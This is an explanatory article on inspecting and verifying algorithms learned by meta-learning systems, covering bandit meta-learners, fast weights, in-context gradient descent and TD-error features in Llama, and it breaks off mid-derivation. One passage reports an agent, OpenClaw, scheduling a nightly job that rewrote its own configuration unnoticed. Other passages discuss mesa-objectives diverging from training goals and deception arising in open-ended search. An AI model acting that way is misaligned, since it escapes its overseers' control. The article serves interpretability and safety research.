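# Inspecting and verifying the learning algorithms that meta-learning discovers

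## What meta-learning produces and where the learned algorithm is kept

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a system over many tasks so that it learns new tasks quickly. Ordinary training gives a neural network one skill, such as telling cats from dogs, while meta-learning gives it a learning algorithm, a procedure for picking up skills. Nobody wrote this algorithm down. It exists only as a large set of numbers that training kept because they worked, so anyone who wants to rely on it first has to find out what it does.

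Most of the examples below come from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward. Hand-written reinforcement learning algorithms need enormous amounts of experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot cook that has to find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Training it from scratch in each home would be slow and possibly dangerous, so the designers train it beforehand on many kitchens, where it learns how to get to know a new one. This requires far more training data, and the resulting algorithm fits the training kitchens and may do worse in unusual ones. The designers also spend their effort on building the environments that shape the learning algorithm instead of writing it themselves.

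### The outer loop and the inner loop

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, each of which pays out at a fixed rate unknown to the player. A player with 100 pulls has to try both levers often enough to tell which is better, then pull the better one often enough to profit. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network (one that carries numbers forward from each step to the next) on 20,000 of these machines, drawing both payout rates at random for each. Before each pull, the network received its last choice of lever, the resulting payout and the pull number. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to raise the total payout.

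The researchers then set the learning rate to zero, so that no weight could change, and gave the network 300 new machines. The network still adapted to each one. They scored it by regret, the expected payout lost by pulling the worse lever. If the two levers have payout rates of 0.7 and 0.4, each wrong pull adds 0.3 to the regret. The network's regret was lower than that of UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard hand-designed methods, and higher than that of the Gittins index, which the researchers treat as the optimum here. The comparison slightly favors the network because it averages the best five of 100 training configurations, although the researchers chose those five on one half of the test machines and scored them on the other. When they withheld the payout input, performance fell to chance.

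The outer loop is training across the 20,000 machines. The inner loop is what the network does during its 100 pulls on one machine, and one run of it, from first contact with a task to the task's end, is called a lifetime. The network learns to explore without being told to. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for RL², a closely related system: when the outer loop rewards the total over several episodes of the same task, later rewards make up for those lost to early exploration, so training favours weights that make the network explore.

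The two loops can run different algorithms. Wang and colleagues' outer loop adjusted weights over thousands of episodes, while the inner loop changes its choices within a single episode. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same arrangement to look for causal reasoning in the inner loop, although the outer loop has no such ability. The learned algorithm also depends on the training tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on machines with two levers whose payout rates always add up to one, so that pulling either lever gives evidence about both. An algorithm learned on such machines can use this link, which UCB and Thompson sampling ignore. An inspector therefore can't tell which algorithm was learned by reading the training code.

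### Why a network with frozen weights can learn

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, describe a network of this kind, a memory-based meta-learner, with two equations:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1})$$
$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (the last lever and its payout), $y_t$ is the output (the probability of pulling each lever) and $s_t$ is the content of the network's memory. The function $f$ produces the output and $g$ updates the memory. Both depend on the weights, which stay constant throughout the lifetime.

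A hand-written player shows why this counts as learning. Its memory is four counters, for wins and losses on the left lever and wins and losses on the right, starting at $s_0 = (0,0,0,0)$. If the first pull is on the left lever and wins, $g$ moves the memory to $(1,0,0,0)$. After ten pulls the memory might be $(3,1,2,4)$, and $f$, which compares the two records, now favours the left. The program hasn't changed since the first pull, but its choices have improved with experience. In the network, the weights correspond to the program and the state corresponds to its variables. Mikulik and colleagues point out that once the weights and the starting state are fixed, the equations define an online learning algorithm. Resetting the state to $s_0$ erases everything learned during the lifetime but leaves the algorithm intact.

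The same authors note that four such counters are enough for optimal play when the levers are independent. Wang and colleagues' network had 48 LSTM memory units, each storing two numbers, for a total of 96 unlabeled numbers. Experiments would have to determine whether these numbers encode anything like the four counters.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, fit the equations too. Their state is the input so far, and $g$ appends the latest item to it. A language model can improve at a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

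### Four places to keep a learning algorithm

In some meta-learning, people design the inner loop. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists several things an outer loop can learn, including the starting weights for an ordinary training run. In that case the inner loop is plain gradient descent, the textbook method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. Inspection is harder when the outer loop learns the procedure itself, which can be stored in four main places.

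**Memory dynamics.** The bandit player is an example. An inspector can read every weight and every value of the state, rewind a lifetime and replay it with one payout changed, or overwrite the memory and watch the next choice. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. The slow weights, which the outer loop set and then froze, hold the learning procedure mixed with general knowledge about the family of tasks. Mikulik and colleagues say that most work on explaining neural networks looks at inputs and outputs or at the content of memory, and that few researchers have studied the internal dynamics that produce them.

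**Fast weights.** Some networks also rewrite part of their own connections during a lifetime. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes a design from Clune's own group in which every connection has a fixed part, set by the outer loop, and a part that changes with the network's activity. These networks outperformed LSTMs on some problems that require holding a lot of information for a long time. An inspector can compare the connections before and after an experience and see exactly which ones changed. It is harder to tell what the changes mean, because one memory may be spread over thousands of connections. The changed connections also process later inputs, so a stored fact can alter how the network learns from then on.

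An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients (the direction in which each weight should move to reduce error) into weight changes, and the usual hand-written one is Adam. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a learned optimizer, which replaces the core of such a rule with a small neural network. At each step, the program updates running statistics of the gradients, computes a few features for each weight, passes these through the network to get a proposed change, rescales the result and multiplies it by a step size that the user picks. The outer loop took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, using four sets of tiny images. The rule then trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its own training. An earlier learned optimizer, VeLO, took 4,000 months on specialised chips and failed to generalize beyond 600 million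 parameters.

A learned optimizer is separate from the model it trains. An inspector can feed it any gradient and plot the resulting update, and much of the surrounding program is ordinary readable code. But a single step gives little idea of a whole run. Celo2 was trained on runs of at most 2,000 steps, and one of its tests lasted 50,000. Moudgil and colleagues also found that the size of the weights changed in an unusual way in models that VeLO was training, which they attributed to VeLO's outer loop having rewarded only the final error. Someone watching the middle of such a run could easily mistake behavior that helps lower the final error for a fault.

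A **plasticity rule** is a formula for how the connection between two neurons changes with their activity. The formula is the learning algorithm, and the changed connections hold what it has learned. The best-known rule, Hebb's, strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. The outer loop can tune such a formula, or train some neurons to turn learning up or down elsewhere in the network. Clune reports that networks with such neurons completely avoided overwriting old skills with new ones, though the networks were small and the problems simple. A plasticity rule may fit on one line, which makes it the easiest of the four to read. Its effects are much harder to understand, because it acts on every connection at once for the network's whole lifetime, and the outcome depends on the wiring and on what the network encounters. Plasticity rules overlap with fast weights, since Clune's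 networks use a Hebbian rule to set their fast weights.

### Which algorithm runs, what it has learned, what it pursues

Suppose an inspector stops the bandit player after 40 pulls and wants to know which algorithm the network is running. It might keep a tally, react to the last few payouts, or do something no textbook describes. Its behaviour alone may not show which. Clune mentions that meta-trained networks have passed tests meant to distinguish planners, which use an internal model of their world, from simpler learners, but adds that the tests are imperfect.

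She may also want to know what the network has learned so far, for instance that the left lever pays about 70% of the time. This is a fact about the state $s_{40}$, and it may be out of date one pull later. The estimate does not identify the algorithm that produced it. Even if she could read the memory perfectly, she might still not know whether the network uses the estimate to collect payouts or to seek out the lever whose payout rate is most uncertain.

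*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) supplies the standard vocabulary for describing what a learned algorithm pursues. In this vocabulary, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The outer loop has a base objective, which for the bandit player is total payout. If the learned algorithm is itself an optimizer, the objective it uses in its search is called its inner objective, or mesa-objective, and may differ from the base objective. Once the weights are frozen, the base objective has no further influence on what the network does, and the network receives the payout only as another input.

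Many learned algorithms have no inner objective in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for anything. A player that compares two tallies and pulls the lever with the better record also earns plenty of reward without searching. Hubinger and colleagues say such systems still have a behavioural objective, the goal that an ideal observer would infer from their behaviour, but for a bottle cap this only describes what it already does. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so its behaviour cannot prove that it is one. This definition may be too strict. The researchers concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push consistently towards some goal, so failing to find a search procedure inside a network would be weak grounds for calling it harmless.

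### Inspection and verification

Inspecting an algorithm means finding out what it computes, and verifying it means establishing that it has a stated property. Wang and colleagues' test on 300 machines measures average performance on a sample, which is useful but is neither inspection nor verification. One might want to verify, for example, that the network always has at least a 90% chance of choosing a lever that has won all 20 of its pulls when the other has lost all 20.

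A computer cannot check every possible history. Each pull has four possible results (two levers, win or lose), so a lifetime of 100 pulls has $4^{100}$ possible histories, or about $10^{60}$. But if inspection showed that the network's choices depend only on the four tallies of these results, a computer could check every case, because there are only about 4.6 million ways to fill four counters with at most 100 pulls. Inspection can therefore make verification feasible, but it is not always necessary. For example, engineers can surround an unreadable algorithm with a simple program that overrides it under stated conditions, and prove things about the program.

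### AI-generating algorithms

Opaque learned algorithms are a worry because of where meta-learning might lead, not because a bandit player is dangerous. Clune's essay is an early and unusually frank account of that direction. He proposed building AI-generating algorithms, in which search discovers the network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. In computer vision, learned features had replaced hand-designed ones once there was enough data and computing power, and he expected hand-designed learning methods to be replaced in the same way. He added that biological evolution had already produced general intelligence by such a route. He thought this approach was more likely than hand-building to reach general AI first, though he said he was highly uncertain.

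Clune also thought it the more dangerous path. Designers would have less control over the values of what emerged, and a training world built on competition might favour violence and deception. The product would probably be "a very large black box". But he added that the networks of 2019 were already inscrutable, and that larger ones might be so opaque that any further opacity would make no difference. He was concerned about timing, because understanding these systems might take many years and would be needed most just as they became powerful. He has since co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that someone will build it regardless, that the benefits probably outweigh the risks, and that open-ended search can itself expose the failures of AI models.

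Later writers on open-ended systems, which keep producing novelty without a fixed goal, have made the concern about values more precise. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) separate what the experimenter wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. They do not regard every gap between these as a defect. Evolution rewarded reproduction, for example, but much of what people value came from caring about other things. If they are right, finding that an agent's inner objective differs from the outer loop's does not show that the difference is harmful. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) favours the approach but acknowledges that such agents may generalize to the wrong goals, and expresses the hope that existing methods for safe exploration will help.

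Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a system that passes a safety check today may fail the same check after it has adapted further. Theirs is a position paper that relies on reported incidents. In one, an AI agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. The file was plain text, but people noticed the drift in the agent's behaviour only two weeks later. Meta-learners with frozen weights have the same problem because their state still changes over a lifetime. A guarantee about their behaviour has to cover every state that experience could lead them into.

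## Reading what was learned when it is stored in activations or fast weights

An audit of frozen weights misses whatever a system learned during its lifetime. After playing on different machines, two copies of Wang and colleagues' bandit player can favor different levers even though their weights remain identical. The difference is in their 96 memory numbers. In a transformer, it would be in the activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token (a word or other small piece of the input).

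To find out what a system learned during its lifetime, an inspector has to record its state as it changes, interpret the recordings, and then alter the state to see whether behaviour changes as she predicted. For the bandit player, she saves the 96 numbers after every pull over a few thousand lifetimes, along with the choices and payouts. She then fits a probe, a simple regression that estimates some quantity from the saved numbers, such as the left lever's win rate so far, and tests it on lifetimes she left out of the fit. The probe has to be simple because a large network might compute the win rate itself from traces of individual payouts, so its success wouldn't show that the player had computed it.

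A good probe score shows that the information is present, but the player may never use it. Suppose the probe reads 0.7 for the left lever. To test whether the player relies on this estimate, the inspector shifts the memory in the direction the probe responds to until the reading is 0.2, then lets the player choose. If the player does rely on it, it should switch to the right lever about as readily as it would after a real run of losses. The inspector also needs a control, an equally large shift in a direction unrelated to the win rate, because almost any large disturbance will spoil a network's play. Predicting the direction and size of the change is a much harder test than predicting that something will change.

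### Fast weights and linear attention

Recording is simplest when a network writes what it learns into a matrix of fast weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace this design to Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s, in which a slow network learned by gradient descent to program the weights of a second network. At each step $t$, the slow weights turn the input into a value $v_t$ (the content to store), a key $k_t$ (the label to store it under) and a query $q_t$ (the label to look up). The network then updates its fast weights $W$ and reads from them:

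$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

The product $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix that holds every number in $v_t$ multiplied by every number in $k_t$. If $W$ starts at zero, the readout works out as

$$W_t q_t = \sum_{j \le t} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_t)$$

The dot product $k_j \cdot q_t$ measures how closely a stored key matches the query, so each stored value contributes to the output in proportion to that match.

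Attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, does nearly the same thing. It compares the current query with every earlier key and adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. Standard attention first passes the match scores through a softmax, which makes them positive, makes them sum to one and exaggerates the largest. Without the softmax, the output is $V(K^\top q) = (VK^\top)q$, where $K$ and $V$ hold all the keys and values so far, and $VK^\top$ is $W_t$. Schlag and colleagues show that, apart from a normalising factor, the equivalence extends to a family of "linear transformers" that replace the softmax with something simpler.

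The two forms compute the same thing, but the list of keys and values is easier to inspect because it keeps every item separate, whereas the matrix adds them all together. An inspector who logs the keys and values as they arrive can still use the sum above to split any readout from the matrix into the contributions of individual items. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies the same identity to ordinary training. It rewrites a linear layer trained by gradient descent as attention over its training examples, which lets researchers show how much each example contributes to a given prediction.

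### When stored items interfere

If we store the number 5 under the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and 10 under $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length one, the fast weights become $5(1, 0) + 10(0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8)$. Looking up $k_1$ then returns 11 instead of 5, because the keys overlap ($k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.6$) and the second item adds 6. Looking up $k_2$ returns 13 instead of 10. The network gets these same wrong numbers when it looks up the items, so an inspector needs them, rather than the stored values, to predict its behaviour.

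Interference disappears only if the keys are all at right angles to each other, which is possible for at most $d$ keys of $d$ numbers each. Schlag and colleagues tested this limit by having networks memorise pairs and then recall one of them. With 64-number keys, linear attention began to accumulate errors at about 60 pairs. Variants that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers handled more pairs before failing, each as it approached its own limit. Softmax attention did better than all of them, although it had difficulty converging fully with more than 500 keys.

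Their remedy is an error-correcting update, the delta rule. Before writing, the network looks up what the memory already returns for the new key, and it stores only the discrepancy:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The network computes a new write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from each input. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the memory holds $(5, 0)$ after the first item and returns 3 for $k_2$, which is 7 below the correct value of 10. The fast weights therefore become $(5, 0) + 7(0.6, 0.8) = (9.2, 5.6)$. Looking up $k_2$ now gives exactly 10, but $k_1$ is still badly off, giving 9.2 instead of 5. The rule helps most when a key gets a new value. Storing 5 and then 8 under the same key leaves 13 in the additive memory and 8 in the corrected one.

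Schlag and colleagues tested this case with sequences of 40 pairs built from only 20 keys, so a key's value often changed partway through. The additive rule failed, and the delta rule did better than every alternative they tried. The delta rule also lowered a small linear transformer's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word) on Wikipedia text from 38.3 to 35.5, against 34.1 for a standard transformer. When they let the fast weights of a larger model accumulate over the text without limiting the context, the additive version failed, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta version reached 29.4.

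An inspector can read from $\beta_t$ how strongly each token altered the memory. However, each write now depends on what the memory already contains. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that linear transformers, by contrast, compute each update without using the previous fast weights. An inspector can't tell what a token wrote from the token alone, so the log has to include the order of events.

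### Architectures that update weights at test time

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent. The squared error on a single item is $\tfrac12\|v_t - W k_t\|^2$, and moving $W$ against its gradient with step size $\beta_t$ gives the formula above. Designers have since built more ambitious learning into the forward pass. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, introduce a mesa-layer, which solves the whole fitting problem afresh at every step instead of taking one step towards a solution:

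$$\hat W_t = \arg\min_W\; \tfrac12\sum_{j \le t}\|v_j - W k_j\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|W\|^2$$

The last term penalises large weights. If the penalty is very weak, the mesa-layer finds $(5, 8.75)$ for the two items above and returns both correctly.

| Update | Fast weights after both items | Lookup of $k_1$ (stored 5) | Lookup of $k_2$ (stored 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (11, 8) | 11 | 13 |
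| Delta rule, $\beta = 1$ | (9.2, 5.6) | 9.2 | 10 |
| Mesa-layer, weak penalty | (5, 8.75) | 5 | 10 |

Test-time training layers, which appeared in 2024, replace the matrix with the weights of a small model, sometimes a two-layer neural network, and update those weights by gradient descent as they process the text. Titans, which Google researchers described at the end of 2024, adds momentum to these updates and gradually removes old content. The older fast-weight literature has also gained new readers, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) connects it to neurobiology.

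These designs make part of the inspector's job easier. A mesa-layer's source code specifies the objective of the inner loop, which is to fit a map from keys to values with the least squared error, so the inspector doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. But the slow weights that determine the keys and values are learned, so she still needs probes to find out what those keys and values mean.

Tracing what each stored item contributed is harder when the memory is a neural network. The readout of a matrix splits into one contribution per stored item, but the readout of a two-layer network does not, because each update changes how later updates act. To find out what one passage contributed, an inspector has to replay the lifetime without it and compare the results. The inspector also has to archive the fast weights, because a checksum of the released model covers only the slow weights. If an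 operator carries the fast weights from one session to the next, two systems with the same checksum can have learned very different things.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

An attention layer can also perform a gradient step that no designer put there. Suppose a prompt contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and then a new input $x_q$ whose $y$ the network has to predict. One way to do this is to fit a linear model $y = Wx$ to the examples. Start from $W = 0$ and take one step, of size $\eta$, on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (y_i - Wx_i)^2$. The gradient at zero is $-\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, so the step gives $W = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and the prediction is

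$$\hat y = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

This is the fast-weight readout again, with $x_i$ as the key, $\eta y_i$ as the value and $x_q$ as the query. A linear attention layer that computes its keys and queries from the inputs and its values from the targets therefore makes the same prediction as a model after one gradient step.

For example, suppose the hidden rule is $y = 2a + b$ for an input $(a, b)$. The prompt contains two examples, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with $y_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = (1, 1)$ with $y_2 = 3$, and the query $x_q = (2, 1)$, for which the right answer is 5. The dot products with the query are $x_1 \cdot x_q = 2$ and $x_2 \cdot x_q = 3$, so with $\eta = 0.4$ the layer predicts $0.4(2 \times 2 + 3 \times 3) = 5.2$. The implied weights after this step are $(2, 1.2)$, which fit the first example exactly and overshoot the second by 0.2. A second layer can repeat the operation on the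 remaining errors, 0 and $-0.2$. This adds $0.4(-0.2 \times 3) = -0.24$ to the prediction, bringing it to 4.96.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote out attention weights that perform a step of gradient descent. Each token holds an input and its target, and the layer subtracts from every target the part predicted by the gradient step, leaving the remaining errors for the next layer.

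### Looking for the gradient step in trained transformers

A construction shows that the algorithm is possible, but training might find something else. So the same researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, never showing it the same problem twice. Each problem had ten examples. Each input was ten numbers between −1 and 1, and a random linear function computed the targets from the inputs. For comparison, the researchers tuned the step size of a layer with the hand-written weights on 10,000 problems. The two layers made almost identical predictions on another 10,000. The researchers also measured how each layer's predictions changed when the query changed. For a linear layer, this reveals the whole linear model it has fitted, and the two layers' models also aligned almost perfectly.

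The researchers acknowledge that different algorithms can give the same answers, so they looked for cases where the trained layer and gradient descent might differ. They corrected the trained weights for an arbitrary scaling factor and averaged them with the hand-written ones, and the resulting layer had the same error as each of the original layers. They also drew inputs from a wider range than in training. Gradient descent with a fixed step size overshoots on larger inputs, and the trained layer's error rose in the same way. This is perhaps the most informative result, because an exact solver would have handled the larger inputs. Finally, they applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. With its updates and gradient descent's both scaled to 0.75 of their size, the layer performed as well as gradient descent for 50 steps.

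The match with gradient descent is weaker in more realistic models. Transformers with two or five linear attention layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up convergence. For the five-layer model, however, the researchers had to tune a step size and a transformation strength for every layer to get this match. Averaging the five-layer weights with the constructed ones raised the error, except in some training runs. Alignment was worse with standard softmax attention than with linear attention.

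When inputs and targets were separate tokens, as words are in text, a two-layer model with softmax attention learned to copy each target next to its input in the first layer. Its error then fell to that of one step of gradient descent, which suggests that the second layer did the learning.

These models had trained on exactly the kind of task they were tested on. The study that introduced the mesa-layer comes closer to how language models train. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next item in sequences, each generated by a different random dynamical system. A single linear layer again learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly. The weights of a six-layer linear model were so regular that a formula with 16 parameters per attention head, instead of 3,200, reproduced its behaviour. The researchers concede that this formula is hard to interpret as an optimisation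 algorithm, so they turned to probes.

The researchers fitted a separate linear probe to each layer's activations. After the first layer of a standard seven-layer softmax transformer, a probe could recover the previous item from the current token's activations, so the network had paired neighbouring items as a fitting procedure would require. Probes for the next item got steadily better in deeper layers, but that alone is weak evidence because any good predictor would show it. Probes for a more specific quantity, the current input multiplied by an approximate inverse of the data matrix, also improved with depth, as the researchers' proposed algorithm implies. With longer context, the seven-layer model's error fell in almost the same way as the error of seven steps of that algorithm. The researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings for best performance rather than to imitate the transformer.

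The theory also reproduces a mistake the models make, which is a reason to trust it more than if it reproduced only their successes. When the researchers gave these models a list of regression examples, the error rose before it fell, a pattern already seen in language models. The first layer pairs every token with the next one, so it correctly pairs each input with its target, but it also pairs each target with the next, unrelated input. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same spurious pairs shows the same early rise.

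Von Oswald and colleagues call this learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, using Hubinger and colleagues' term. Its inner objective is the squared prediction error on the sequence so far, and in the single-layer case a person can read that objective off the weights. This is a real success for inspection, but the network only makes predictions, and its inner objective is about as close to the outer loop's as it could be.

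### The dispute over gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers run a faster algorithm. The best linear fit requires the inverse of a matrix $S$ built from the inputs. Newton's iteration approximates the inverse by improving a guess $M$ repeatedly:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

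If $S$ is the number 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.218 and 0.246, approaching 0.25 without any division. On harder problems, this method needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. The number of gradient steps grows in proportion to the condition number, which measures how unevenly the data spread in different directions, while the number of Newton iterations grows only with its logarithm.

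Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer on linear regression and fitted a new readout to every layer to track how its prediction improved across layers. They then measured how similar each layer's errors were to those of several algorithms, including Newton's method and gradient descent, after a given number of iterations. Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient steps. The transformer also handled very uneven data, on which plain gradient descent performs poorly.

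This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in deep softmax models. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that their deeper models outperform it. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. Fu and colleagues themselves report later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's iteration by approximating the inverse implicitly. If both accounts allow a transformation of the inputs that changes from layer to layer, they describe nearly the same computation.

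Showing that a transformer can run a particular algorithm doesn't help choose between the accounts either, because transformers can run so many. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that two layers of linear attention can carry out a Newton step for matrix inversion, and that linear attention with additional components can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression.

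*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) acknowledges that it is also hard to define mathematically what learning gradient descent would mean for general functions. The regression experiments avoid this difficulty because a linear model has one obvious set of weights to follow. For classification, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn from examples by a form of gradient descent that compares inputs through a kernel, a function that scores their similarity. Other researchers prefer Bayesian accounts of in-context learning. These need not conflict with the gradient descent account, since a regularised least-squares fit is also the most probable answer under suitable assumptions about the data.

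A more serious objection concerns language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that evidence that some transformer weights implement gradient descent gives little support to the much stronger claim that in-context learning in ordinary pretrained models is gradient descent. Language models train on natural text, which doesn't consist of neat lists of examples from one family of tasks. The hand-written construction also needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but the researchers found that the matrices in LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, are far less sparse.

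The sparsity argument is less damaging than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, their construction is not unique. Only certain products of the matrices have to match. For instance, rotating the keys and queries together fills the key and query matrices with non-zero entries but leaves every match score unchanged.

Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning can't be equivalent to gradient descent because the two respond differently to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a full batch gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. The researchers measured this sensitivity in LLaMA-7B on a news-classification task, using ten orderings of eight examples. Order sensitivity rules out full-batch gradient descent as an exact description, but not every gradient-based learner. The delta rule favours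 recent items, and because earlier tokens in a language model can't use later ones, even a built-in gradient procedure would depend on order. However, Shen and colleagues also tested two variants that can depend on order, SGD and Adam, and still report that in-context learning and gradient descent respond to order differently.

They also compared prompting with fine-tuning all or parts of LLaMA-7B. The two changed the model's output distribution in different ways, and the gap varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis, which seems right. Their fine-tuning comparison tests whether prompting resembles gradient descent on the model's own weights. The small-model experiments instead concern an implicit linear model that exists only in the activations, and nobody knows where to look for its counterpart in a large language model. Von Oswald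 and colleagues expect linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. An inspector can therefore treat in-context gradient descent as well established for shallow linear models on regression, as one of several close descriptions for deeper ones, and as a conjecture for language models.

### Temporal-difference errors in a language model

With a pretrained language model, an inspector can start from a signal that a known learning algorithm would need and look for that signal in the activations. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta. They looked for the temporal-difference (TD) error, which many reinforcement learning algorithms use to learn the value of actions:

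$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ is the current estimate of the reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a learner values going left at 4, receives no reward for the move and reaches a situation it values at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 4 = 5$, so the learner should raise its estimate for going left.

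In the first experiment, Llama made two left-or-right choices per episode and received a reward only after the second. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, and its choices in the first seven episodes were random to help it explore. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best policy, while the smaller 8B model stayed near chance. A Q-learning model, which updates its estimates with TD errors, fit Llama's choices better than a model that uses only immediate reward (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). A model that repeats past choices fit worse than chance, at 5,745.

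The researchers then recorded Llama's activations, which have 8,192 numbers per token at each of 80 blocks. For each block they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs the activations from a few features in a larger learned set, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. A feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. It jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or landed in an unexpected place. This correlation accounts for about a third of the variation, and chance could have inflated it because it was the highest among the features of all 80 blocks.

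This makes the causal tests more important. Before each choice, the researchers replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction after setting the TD feature to zero. Llama earned significantly less, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Zeroing the feature least correlated with the TD error in that block did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When the researchers set the TD feature to −10 instead, later activations tracked the values and TD errors much less closely. Llama evidently uses the feature, and changing it disrupts the quantities that a TD error should update. A stricter test would set the error for one action to a chosen value and predict how much more or less often Llama picks that action, as in the bandit example.

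In a second experiment, Llama read the moves and rewards of Q-learning agents navigating a five-by-five grid and had to predict their next moves. It predicted the same moves less well when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just memorising the path. Features again tracked values and TD errors. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error reduced accuracy significantly, while switching off control features made very little difference. The values that the features tracked belonged to the agents Llama was predicting, so a value signal in a model's activations doesn't show that the model is pursuing what the signal measures.

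Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, studied a single language model and did not work out which circuits compute the error. In their last experiment, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named nodes in three clusters and had to predict the next node. Features correlated more strongly with the kind of map of the network that TD learning builds (0.62) than with a simple table of observed transitions (0.49). Switching off the best TD feature, in block 64, cut prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. This is a sizeable loss because every node has at least four neighbours, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about a quarter of the time. The correlation with the TD error recovered quickly in later blocks. An inspector who removes a feature and sees little change in behaviour therefore can't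 conclude that the feature was unused, since later layers may have rebuilt the signal from other information.

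## Checking a meta-learner's predictions against exact Bayesian answers

Demircan and colleagues had to train autoencoders and run several causal tests to find one learning signal inside Llama. If a meta-learner makes forecasts, an inspector can also run a simpler check without examining the network's internals. For some families of tasks, she can calculate the best possible forecast after each observation and compare the network's forecast with it.

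### Why training on log loss aims at the Bayesian forecast

Suppose the outer loop draws a hidden task $\theta$, such as a coin with a particular bias, with probability $P(\theta)$, and then draws a sequence of observations $x$ from that task. By forecasting one observation at a time, the network gives the whole sequence a probability $q(x)$. Its penalty is the log loss, $-\log q(x)$, which is large if it gave a low probability to what happened. The average penalty over all tasks and sequences is

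$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\log q(x) = -\sum_x P(x)\log q(x), \qquad P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta).$$

A forecaster that used $P$ itself would have an average penalty of $-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$. The network's excess over this is

$$\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} \;\ge\; 0.$$

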